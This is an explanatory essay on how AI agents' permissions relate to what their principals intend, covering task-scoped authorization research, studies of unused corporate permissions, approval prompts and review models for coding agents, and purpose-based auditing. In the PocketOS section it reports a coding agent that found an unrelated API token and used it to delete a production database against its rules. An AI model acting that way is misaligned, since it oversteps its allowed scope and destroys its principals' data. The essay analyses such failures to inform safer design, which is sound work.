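Precision is the share of approved requests that were correct, and recall is the share of needed tools that the matcher approved. On ASTRA, recall falls from 0.99 for tasks that need one tool to 0.57 for tasks that need three. These errors compound because a task usually fails if any needed tool is missing. If the three decisions were independent, only 0.57³, or about 19%, of three-tool tasks would have every needed tool approved. When El Helou and colleagues considered the decisions for a task together, the rate of wrongly withheld access reached 0.78.

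The difference between the datasets matters more than GPT-4o's exact scores, which a newer model would probably improve on. El Helou and colleagues attribute the gap in recall on three-tool tasks to wording, since ASTRA's tasks imply the tools while Toucan's tend to state them explicitly. "Clear the invoice backlog" is much more like an ASTRA task because it doesn't name any tools.

Choosing the right tools does not determine what inputs they should receive. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer that the user's task implies. It therefore introduces PAuth, a system that authorises specific operations with specific inputs. On the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that dividing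 a request into such precise pieces can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more than the user intended.

### Comparing roles with tasks

Noyan measured how much narrower an agent's permissions become when a system considers the task as well as the role. Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* had proposed the system's three-layer design. A role ceiling lists what each department may ever use, a classifier predicts which permissions a particular task needs, and a set of prohibitions removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. The agent receives a permission only if all three layers allow it.

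The data consist of 600 artificial requests in an invented company with six departments. Each request is labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights total 31. The main score is the share of that total weight the system removes.

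The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weight, the classifier alone 84.2%, and the two together 84.4%. Adding the prohibitions changed nothing. Noyan concludes that granting access by role has done organisations measurable harm, and the gap between the role ceiling and the classifier is large. But the score counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With the classifier alone, 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%, because it removed a permission the classifier had granted in two cases, and the task needed that permission in both.

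This doesn't prove that ceilings are useless, because every request in the data was legitimate and the ceiling had no improper requests to stop. Noyan makes a similar argument for the prohibitions. When the classifier wasn't working, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weight of three departments' ceilings, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks they blocked, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden combination. Noyan recommends applying such prohibitions while the agent works, so that it loses the second permission only if it has already used the first. Dynamic separation of duty works in much the same way.

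Before running the tests, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision should be at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements. At Noyan's preferred setting, the small model had a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, reduced that to 11% at its standard setting, but precision fell to 0.842. Noyan blames many of the remaining errors on the permissions, because a single permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive records.

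### Short requests and long-standing rules

Some requests almost define their own limits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. Other requests, such as "Clear the invoice backlog", leave out most of the details. The paper also notes that tasks are often underspecified, and that people like being able to leave details for an agent to work out later.

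The system therefore has to guess the scope, and making it more cautious overall won't necessarily help. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions the work required and included ones that were unnecessary or sensitive. A more cautious model would include fewer of the unnecessary or sensitive permissions but leave out more of the required ones.

Someone who favours relying on organisational records can also argue that a newly hired bookkeeper told to "clear the backlog" knows not to approve their own payments. The bookkeeper knows this from knowing that offices have rules about money, not from the request itself. If an agent needs those rules to understand the request, its knowledge of what people want doesn't come only from the task.

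This objection succeeds against the strictest version of the view. Conseca already relies on information from outside the request, such as the list of work addresses, and would write worse policies without it. But the objection doesn't show that permissions should be treated as instructions. Organisational records may be better treated as evidence, in Wei and Xiong's sense. A staff list that names Dee as an approver can help the agent decide where to send a payment, but it can't add any effects to the grant.

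### Combining the task with the permissions

The natural reply is to let the agent act only if the task includes the action and the account permits it, and to have it ask a person when the two disagree or the task is unclear. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, includes a check that compares the object, content, operation and recipient of each call with the authorised scope and returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". It also returns "uncertain" if the model doing the comparison fails, so a technical fault never counts as permission.

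For Cai's agent, the combination might work like this.

| Possible action | Part of the task? | Permitted? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices in the backlog | yes | yes | goes ahead |
| Create payments for undisputed invoices | probably | yes | goes ahead |
| Approve those payments | unclear | yes | asks |
| Correct a supplier's old bank details | unclear | no | refers it to Fay |
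| List what every supplier charges | no | yes | leaves it alone |

The task rules out touching the price list, even though the agent's permissions allow it. An agent can't change bank details under the ceiling, even if it argues that it needs to do so to clear an invoice. Neither the task nor the ceiling settles whether the agent should approve payments, because the request is vague and p3 is still in the matrix.

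Combining the two also gives less protection in an office with many over-grants. If the system wrongly includes an action in the task, the ceiling blocks it only when the account lacks the permission. Assuming the two kinds of error are independent, the ceiling would block half of these actions in the lax office, where half of unwanted actions are permitted, and 95% in the strict office. The combination blocks more wanted actions too, because each one has to pass two imperfect checks. If the system recognises 57% of the tools a task needs, as on ASTRA's hardest tasks, and 95% of those are permitted, the agent can use only 54% of the tools it needs.

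Asking a person can resolve some of these cases, and commercial products already commonly do this. According to Wei and Xiong, OpenAI advises businesses to use agents with task-scoped authority and enforced boundaries. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. By default, Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked users to make decisions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

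Frequent questions can become a formality. Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, Gmail users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) mentions one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether most of those prompts were reasonable or many users had stopped reading them.

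It also matters whom the agent asks. MiniScope treats the user as the final authority on permissions, which makes sense for someone's own Gmail account. But if Cai's agent asks Cai whether it may approve the payments and Cai agrees, one person has authorised both steps. The agent should ask Cai's manager or one of the approvers instead.

The agent can often avoid the question by choosing a plan that needs less authority. It could create the payments and leave them for Dee and Eli, which fits the request and would cause little more than a short delay. This doesn't help it choose between paying everything today and spreading the payments over the month, because both plans need the same permissions.

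## How often a grant was never meant

All three views work less well as grants like Cai's p3 become more common. These over-grants are hard to count because no log records what the principals would endorse if they thought about it. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how permissions accumulate, how many of them get used, and what happens when somebody checks them.

### How permissions accumulate

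*Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) reports on visits to retail and investment banks, including three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. The large investment banks had thousands of information systems, so they struggled to work out which permissions a new employee needed. They commonly copied the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. The new employee then got everything that person had collected, whether or not the new job required it. Copying also makes one person's leftover access harder for policy mining to detect, because it becomes a pattern shared by more than one employee.

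Employees often moved between divisions and kept their old access. IT staff joked that one could trace a person's career through their permissions. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, an accounts payable clerk keeps the ability to write checks after a promotion, to help at busy times. If the new job also allows the clerk to edit and delete the records of those checks, the clerk could steal money and get around the usual controls. This case is less clear-cut than Cai's because somebody had a reason for keeping the old permission, though nobody wanted the clerk to have both. A manager who considered each permission separately could endorse both without noticing the problem.

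Many bankers also reported to several managers for different projects, and it was often unclear who owned a file or who should approve access to it. Where there was no obvious manager to ask, IT departments tended to give people whatever access they requested, and then couldn't tell when they no longer needed it. Such a grant is good evidence that the employee wanted the access at the time, but not that anyone responsible for the data wanted them to have it.

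People also gave Sinclair and colleagues examples in which 50% to 90% of those with access to a particular data store had access they no longer needed. These were individual examples, not a measured average. The percentages are also of people, not permissions, so an employee with one leftover permission among hundreds counts as much as an employee with fifty.

Newer software can produce over-grants in bulk. *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) presents research by Oso, which sells permissions software, and Cyera, a data-security company. In the companies they examined that use Salesforce, a system for managing customer records, more than 80% of access came from profiles, which are bundles of permissions. Companies add permissions to a profile as new needs arise, and everyone with that profile receives them. Many of the companies had made about 5% of their users administrators,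 but in some the figure was nearly 30%.

### What the usage figures count

Oso and Cyera also found that 2.4 million workers used only 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. A single use was enough for a permission to count as used, so someone who could read a thousand documents and opened one had used the permission to read. The figure therefore isn't low merely because people open few of the documents available to them.

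Among workers who used any permission, the share was 17%. Much of the unused access therefore belonged to people who never did anything in the application. For an agent acting for someone who does use the application, 17% is the more relevant figure.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) also reports that only 4% of workers take any action in most applications over 90 days. This is different from the 4% of permissions that are used. If everyone held the same number of permissions, and 4% of workers used 17% of theirs, only 0.7% of all permissions would be used. To reach 4%, the active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions, which is possible if a few busy applications account for a large share of them.

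Oso acknowledges that its data cover only companies that already take security seriously enough to buy tools for it. Other companies might therefore have even more unused access. But some companies may buy such tools because their permissions are already disorganized.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives a still lower figure of 1%, based on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems. This is not a good estimate for employees because it also covers programs and other machine identities, which outnumbered people ten to one. More than 80% of these machine identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days.

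The share of permissions used also depends on how many exist. The main cloud platforms had over 40,000 between them, and more than half of the identities Microsoft examined had access to everything. An identity with 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 different ones to reach 1%. Whoever gave it full access made one decision, probably for convenience, without considering each permission. Microsoft also had an interest in the result, and ends its report by recommending its own product for managing permissions.

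The highest figure comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied 447,238 workflows, the files that tell GitHub how to build, test or release software automatically. They found that 99.8% were overprivileged because they could change the repository's code as well as read it. They reasoned that most building, testing and releasing only requires reading the code. Some workflows need to change files, so "overprivileged" is partly a judgement about what workflows ought to do.

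More importantly, write access was GitHub's default. GitLab, a competing service, didn't give the equivalent jobs write access to its own repositories unless developers set it up. The 99.8% therefore mostly reflects one decision by GitHub, which hundreds of thousands of developers left in place. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), 71.2% of workflows still didn't specify any permissions.

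If nearly every workflow can write to its repository, write access is almost no evidence of what a particular workflow's author wanted. A read-only restriction is much more informative, because the author had to choose it.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites the Microsoft and GitHub figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. The figures support that conclusion, but Microsoft counted permissions that nobody had used, and Koishybayev and colleagues counted workflows with more access than the researchers considered necessary. Neither group asked the owners which permissions they would want to remove.

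### Unused is not the same as unwanted

Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. This would often be true, but many permissions are for things that rarely happen.

Suppose someone in the accounts office uses a permission once a year, to close the annual accounts. A 90-day log from a random time of year has about a 75% chance of missing that day, which would make the permission look unused. Similarly, if Fay uses p4 to change suppliers' bank details twice a year on average, at random times, a 90-day log has a 61% chance of containing no such change.

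Watching for a full year would solve the problem for annual tasks but not for emergency access, and it would not reliably identify permissions that people hold to cover for a colleague. Suppose Eli approves payments only when Dee is away. If Dee takes no leave that year, Eli's p3 and Cai's p3 look identical in the log, even though the office needs Eli's and has forgotten about Cai's.

Heavy use can be misleading too. Sinclair and colleagues describe a large bank whose security group found much of the bank's important data in Excel spreadsheets instead of the secure systems where it belonged. The group then bought software to restrict the movement of those files. An analyst inferring the bank's wishes from its logs would have concluded that it wanted employees to keep important data in spreadsheets.

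The share of unused permissions can therefore be higher or lower than the share of over-grants. As the earlier Bayesian calculation showed, an analyst also needs to know how often people use permissions their principals don't want them to use. The analyst can't get that number from logs, because somebody first has to decide which permissions are unwanted.

### Access reviews

In an access review, an organisation asks employees or managers which permissions people should keep. Sinclair and colleagues spent three weeks at an investment bank that was finishing an access review of all the applications relevant to Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on financial reporting. Employees reviewed their own access first, and then their managers reviewed it. Most employees lost 30% to 50% of their permissions.

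This comes closer than usage data to measuring over-grants, because people judged the permissions. In the invented offices from the earlier Bayesian calculation, 68% of grants were unwanted in the lax office and 17% in the strict one. The bank's result lies between them. If it is roughly right, an agent that assumed the bank wanted every permission in those applications would have been wrong about a third to a half of them.

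But the review also removed permissions that people needed. Some employees didn't recognise a permission they used every day, because its description was unclear or missing, or because they didn't know that a green button on their screen opened a particular application. Others gave up access to one application without realising that their work in another depended on it. Employees also had an incentive to give up too much, because they knew that their managers would look at the list next and that they could only make a good impression by shortening it. At this stage they gave up 15% of their access to applications, which was more than the staff running the review had expected.

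These mistakes mean that some of the 30% to 50% were not over-grants. Some over-grants also probably survived, because some business units took little part in the review. Sinclair and colleagues don't give a corrected figure, so the true share of over-grants could be higher or lower than the reduction.

After an overzealous review, more of the blanks are mistakes, so an agent should treat each one as weaker evidence that the office doesn't want the action. The surviving grants become stronger evidence that it does, but only if somebody examined them, so the record should show which ones a person confirmed.

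Even careful answers go out of date. Cai could have moved from approver to clerk the day after a manager correctly confirmed p3. The bank's staff had to work from a snapshot of the permissions to finish the review, and they updated it a few times. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure. In another, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks.

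### Approval prompts

A prompt that asks the user to approve an action just before the agent takes it avoids this delay. It also concerns a particular action by a particular agent. If people read prompts carefully, their answers should be excellent evidence of what they want.

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier is for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and comes from the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. In both, Anthropic was promoting auto mode, an alternative in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions so that users see fewer prompts.

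To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Even so, the result suggests that an approval is very weak evidence. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by at most 1.16, even if they approve every harmless one. Late in a long session, the figure would be about 1.05. A refusal is much better evidence, since people rarely refuse anything.

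Users seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may have been sent back for changes, but even then users were comparing the plan with what they wanted. Cai's manager would find it easier to judge a plan to pay the whole backlog without a second signature than to judge 300 separate payment requests.

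Prompts can also create new over-grants. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, for example, which Anthropic considers practically the same as letting it run any command. A user who wanted to stop an interruption has then created a broad, explicit and permanent grant, which a later reader could easily mistake for a considered decision to trust the agent with everything.

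Anthropic's auto mode, however, sets aside the broadest of these rules while it is running and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The company says many users created the broad rules for convenience when they were approving commands by hand. It overrides some explicit grants because of how it thinks they came about.

The model that reviews actions in auto mode can make a similar mistake about consent. In an early test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic describes the model as relying on "approval-shaped evidence". Cai's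 p3 could mislead an agent in the same way, because it looks like approval for something nobody has recently considered.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent used an over-grant to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account soon afterwards, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

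Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's own account that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after an event on 23 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) says Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the API token it needed, a code that programs use in place of a password, in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume contained the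 production database and its backups, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The token allowed far more than its purpose required. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account, the widest access Railway offered. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and carried out the request. Deleting the volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum.

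Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says the right kind existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation page lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, and a single environment within a project. Crane was therefore wrong to say that tokens could not be limited to one environment. But the three types differ in how much of the account they reach, not in which operations they allow, so none was limited to managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production system, even the narrowest token that could manage them might also have been able to delete the production database.

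Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says he didn't know it could delete storage and would never have kept it in a file if he had. He wrote this after a public disaster and had reason to defend himself, but Abdelwahab agrees that the token had more access than the work required, and blames the default path through Railway's own software.

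The agent's instructions were narrower still. It had a task in the staging environment, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its rules also prohibited running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so this rule did not literally cover storage volumes, although its purpose plainly extended to them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that deleting a volume was far worse than the commands the rule named. Crane called this a confession, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than that word suggests, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and it may not match what caused the action.

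Some critics said Crane had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age. He has a point, since someone can leave a token in a file that an agent can read without deciding that the agent should use it. But Railway's system couldn't detect how the agent had obtained the token.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's missing data, although early reports made the loss look permanent. PocketOS had first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say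 the data was restored 30 minutes after they made contact. Crane wrote that Railway still had no answer for him more than 30 hours after the deletion, so the data was missing for over a day. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

One incident can't show how common such over-grants are, but it does show how the views differ in practice. If permissions are the specification, the deletion was acceptable. If they are evidence of intent, the token's wide access was weak evidence, because it came from a default. A log of the token's past use would have been more helpful, since it would presumably have contained only changes to domains, and the unused power to delete storage was in fact unwanted. If intent comes from the task, the agent should have stopped and asked, but it had misjudged what the task covered. A token that could only manage domains would have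 prevented the deletion despite that mistake.

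## What permissions leave unsaid

Suppose the accounts office reviewed every permission, removed Cai's p3 and found nothing else to correct. Cai's agent could no longer approve payments, but it would still have to clear the backlog using p1 and p2. Even a correct matrix leaves out much of what the agent needs to know to do this. It doesn't specify what the agent must do or for what purpose, and it rarely limits how much the agent may pay or when. A blank in the matrix could also be either a refusal or an oversight.

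### Permission and duty

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work in the 1950s started the modern logic of norms, defined duty in terms of permission. An action is a duty if there is no permission to leave it undone. With O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted":

O(pay) = not P(not pay)

The access-control matrix has a column for creating payments but none for not creating them, so it can't record whether an agent is allowed to leave a payment uncreated. The payment system checks requests, so if Ana's agent ignores the electricity bill until the supplier cuts off the power, there is no request to refuse or log.

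Ana and Ben also hold identical permissions, so the matrix can't show which of them has to pay a particular bill. Their agents might pay the bill twice if both treat p2 as a duty, or leave it unpaid if both treat p2 as an option. The office would settle this with a due date and a list of which clerk handles which supplier, and it probably keeps both outside the permission system.

### Two meanings of "the system let me"

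In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission. An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also considered it and decided to allow it. If the authority hasn't yet ruled on a new kind of action, somebody who performs it breaks no rule but can't claim that the authority approved it.

"The system let me" can mean "I broke no rule" or "the office has decided that this is acceptable". Someone who says it in their own defence usually wants the listener to accept the second meaning, but often has evidence only for the first.

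A "yes" in the matrix is not always a strong permission, even though the system denies access by default and somebody had to make an exception. One grant can cover actions that its author never considered, such as foreign payments added by a later software update. Blanks are ambiguous too, because the system refuses the request whether or not anyone thought about it.

| What the office decided | What the system does | Example |
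|---|---|---|
| Considered it and allowed it | allows it | Fay edits bank details |
| Never considered it, but a broad grant covers it | allows it | Ana pays a supplier in a foreign currency |
| Never considered it, and no system checks it | allows it | Ben emails a supplier about a disputed invoice |
| Considered it and forbade it | refuses it | Ana approves a payment |
| Never considered it, and no grant covers it | refuses it | Dee creates a payment while all the clerks are ill |

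An agent that is refused should stop in either case, but what it should ask for next differs. Dee's agent would be asking for a decision that nobody has made yet, while Ana's would be asking the office to reverse one and should expect to need a much better reason.

Some policy languages can distinguish a request that a rule forbids from one that no rule covers. XACML, a standard language for attribute-based rules, allows a policy to return "not applicable" as well as "permit" and "deny". A system that denies by default refuses the request in both cases, so an agent benefits from the distinction only if the system passes on the policy's original answer.

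### How much, and when

Many payment systems can cap a single payment, but such a cap doesn't limit the total. If a manager wants to spend no more than $20,000 on the backlog, somebody has to track the spending, which is harder when an agent shares its work with other agents. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. Likewise, two helper agents allowed to spend $20,000 each could spend $40,000 of the office's money.

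Zhou and Zhang propose that each agent reserve part of the shared limit before spending it. The system must check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, because otherwise both agents could claim the last $500.

Retries can also break a limit. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. Ordinary software can safely resend the request with the same identifier, because the bank will recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, perhaps splitting the payment or using another tool, and the bank would treat this as a new request. Removing p2 at this point would stop the retry but would not show whether the first payment went through. Until the bank confirms what happened, the agent should treat the money as possibly spent.

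### Purpose as part of a plan

Permission p1 lets Cai's agent read invoices for any purpose, so the permission alone doesn't show what Cai wants them read for. Auditors face a similar problem under HIPAA, the US law on medical information. Hospital staff may use a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing, so an auditor has to determine what each use was for.

One approach attaches a purpose to each role. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, object that this doesn't explain how to choose the purpose, and that people acting in a role can do things that don't serve its purpose. They also point out that the order of actions matters. If a specialist can only analyse X-rays, sending the patient's record to the specialist before taking the X-ray can't be for treatment, although sending it afterwards might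 be.

The three researchers developed their alternative further in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). They hold that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
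- a set of actions, including "stop", which does nothing from then on
- the probability t(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a), which measures how much the action serves the purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

Each purpose has its own reward function. The value of an action, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, is:

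Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [sum of t(s, a, s′) × V(s′) over every next state s′]

V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) of any action available in state s. An action fits the purpose if it is optimal, meaning Q(s, a) = V(s), and either is "stop" or has Q(s, a) > 0. Requiring a positive Q excludes redundant steps that carry no penalty and achieve nothing, which would otherwise tie with stopping.

In the main example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice for a special analysis. The physician owns the practice, so the auditor suspects a profit motive. In the auditor's model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise, the practice's analysis leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth nothing. Tschantz and colleagues leave γ open. If it is 0.9, the values are:

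| Situation | Action | Value for treatment | Fits the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray is clear | diagnose | 12 | yes |
| X-ray is clear | send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | no, because diagnosing at once is better |
| X-ray is unclear | send the record | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | yes |
| Diagnosis made, or analysis failed | send the record | 0 | no, because it is redundant |

If the log shows that the physician sent a clear X-ray, the auditor can conclude that the physician did not send it only for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, the audit is inconclusive, because a physician who only wanted the fee would also have done best by sending it. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". A longer record might help, since a physician who cared only about fees would have sent the clear X-rays too. But it would not expose a physician who wanted the fees and was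 careful to send only unclear X-rays.

The method can therefore rule out a purpose but never confirm one. If staff may use records only for treatment, it can prove a violation by showing that their actions don't fit treatment. It can also prove compliance with a rule against using records for profit, by showing that the actions don't fit that purpose.

To find out whether people understand purpose in this way, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 187 people about a hospital that shares records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had disobeyed it. Most people evidently judge purpose by the plan, not the result. But the respondents knew the plan, which a log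 doesn't record.

### What the planning model needs

Suppose Cai's agent, while clearing the backlog, opens three years of paid invoices from every supplier. If it would have made the same payments without reading them, reading them was unnecessary and so did not serve the task. But the agent may have been checking for duplicates, and skipping that check could have meant paying a bill twice. To decide whether reading the invoices served the task, an auditor would have to know how common duplicates are and whether catching one is worth a delay.

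The access policy lists some of the actions the agent could take, and the log records some of what it did. The auditor has to get the states, the probabilities, the rewards and the discount factor from people who know the work. The log may also omit something essential, such as whether an invoice was in dispute when the agent paid it.

Reading is especially hard to model because it changes what the reader knows, not the state of the accounts. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner always knows the current state, so reading looks pointless unless the auditor adds its effects by hand. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing therefore use a partially observable version, in which the planner may be uncertain about the state and can act to learn more.

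The models also grow quickly. In another example from the 2012 paper, a physician can prepare for future patients by studying or by reading their records in a regional database. A model that tracks the physician's last two actions has 64 states, and one that tracks the last three has 625. On a laptop of the time, an unoptimised program took at most 27 seconds per audit with the smaller model and up to 70 minutes with the larger one.

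The exercise did produce a result that a hospital could use. If each patient has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the physician's next patient, reading a record is justified only if it improves that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. Hardly any record could be that useful, so the hospital could tell its physicians not to read a patient's record unless that patient is much more likely than average to need care. The physicians wouldn't have to do the calculation themselves. Similarly, Cai's manager could calculate in advance when searching old invoices for duplicates is worthwhile, and give the agent a simple rule.

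The model has two further limits that would affect an office. It compares people with a perfect planner, so an honest clerk with a clumsy plan looks like a violator. It also has trouble with mixed purposes. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive if he were attending only one, but he has time for both only if he flies. Each flight then seems to be for both purposes, although few people would expect the lecture's organisers to pay for his flight to New York.

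They conclude that these difficulties help justify separation of duty and conflict-of-interest rules, even when such rules make work less efficient. If nobody may approve a payment they created, the office doesn't have to work out why Cai's agent would do so.

### Alerts and emergency overrides

Audit rules can be better evidence of what people want than grants are. If the payment system alerts a manager to every payment above $5,000, somebody has considered large payments, decided not to block them, and expects some of them to be wrong. Cai's agent could not learn all of this from p2 alone.

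The threshold also depends on costs. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, a review costs $5 of a manager's time, and a review always recovers the money. Reviewing a payment of L dollars is then worthwhile if:

L ÷ 1,000 > 5

This gives a threshold of $5,000. The office has decided only that looking for mistakes below $5,000 would cost more than it saved, not that those mistakes are acceptable. An alert doesn't mean that the office suspects a particular payment, since 999 in 1,000 are fine. An agent with a good reason to pay $8,000 should pay it and leave a note that makes the manager's review easy.

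The US certification rule for health record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires systems to record actions on health information by default. Unlike an alert, an entry in such a log is not evidence that anyone found the action suspicious or approved of it, because nobody singled it out.

An emergency override, which hospitals often call "breaking the glass", warns users that they don't normally have access to a record, lets them in if they give a reason, and sends the case for review. The accounts office could let a clerk approve an urgent payment this way while both approvers are away. This would be a strong permission in von Wright's sense, since somebody considered the case and allowed it, but it holds only when the reason is true and serious enough.

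A text box for justifying an emergency override is a weak safeguard when an AI agent fills it in, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. The agent should therefore check that the emergency exists before it writes a reason. It should also not treat past overrides as general permission, since each one depended on its own reason.

### Looking for the reason behind each access

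Hospitals rely on reviewing access after the fact because precise permissions are hard to write. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, note that medical students and junior doctors may change departments every week, and that wrongly refusing access can harm a patient. Hospitals therefore give many more people access to a record than have a reason to open it, and log what those people do. But the University of Michigan's hospitals logged about 4.5 million accesses in one week, too many for anyone to read.

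Fabbri and LeFevre proposed that the reason for an access is usually recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects her to him, which explains why he opened her record. They define an explanation as a chain of matching entries that starts with the patient in the log and ends with the user who opened the record. An appointment with someone else wouldn't explain Dr Dave's access, because it doesn't lead to him.

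The same kind of chain can explain thousands of accesses, so a program can search for the common ones. It starts from the patient and adds one link at a time, keeping only chains that cover at least 1% of the accesses in the log. Adding a link can never increase the number of accesses a chain covers, so the program can safely drop any chain that falls below 1%. An administrator then reviews the results.

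The test used the week's log, which covered about 124,000 patients and 12,000 users. Simple explanations written by hand covered 90% of accesses. Most of these were repeat accesses, which the method explains by the same person's earlier access to the record. A direct link through an appointment, a visit or a document explained only 11% of first accesses, mainly because the hospital books appointments with doctors and not with the nurses who work with them.

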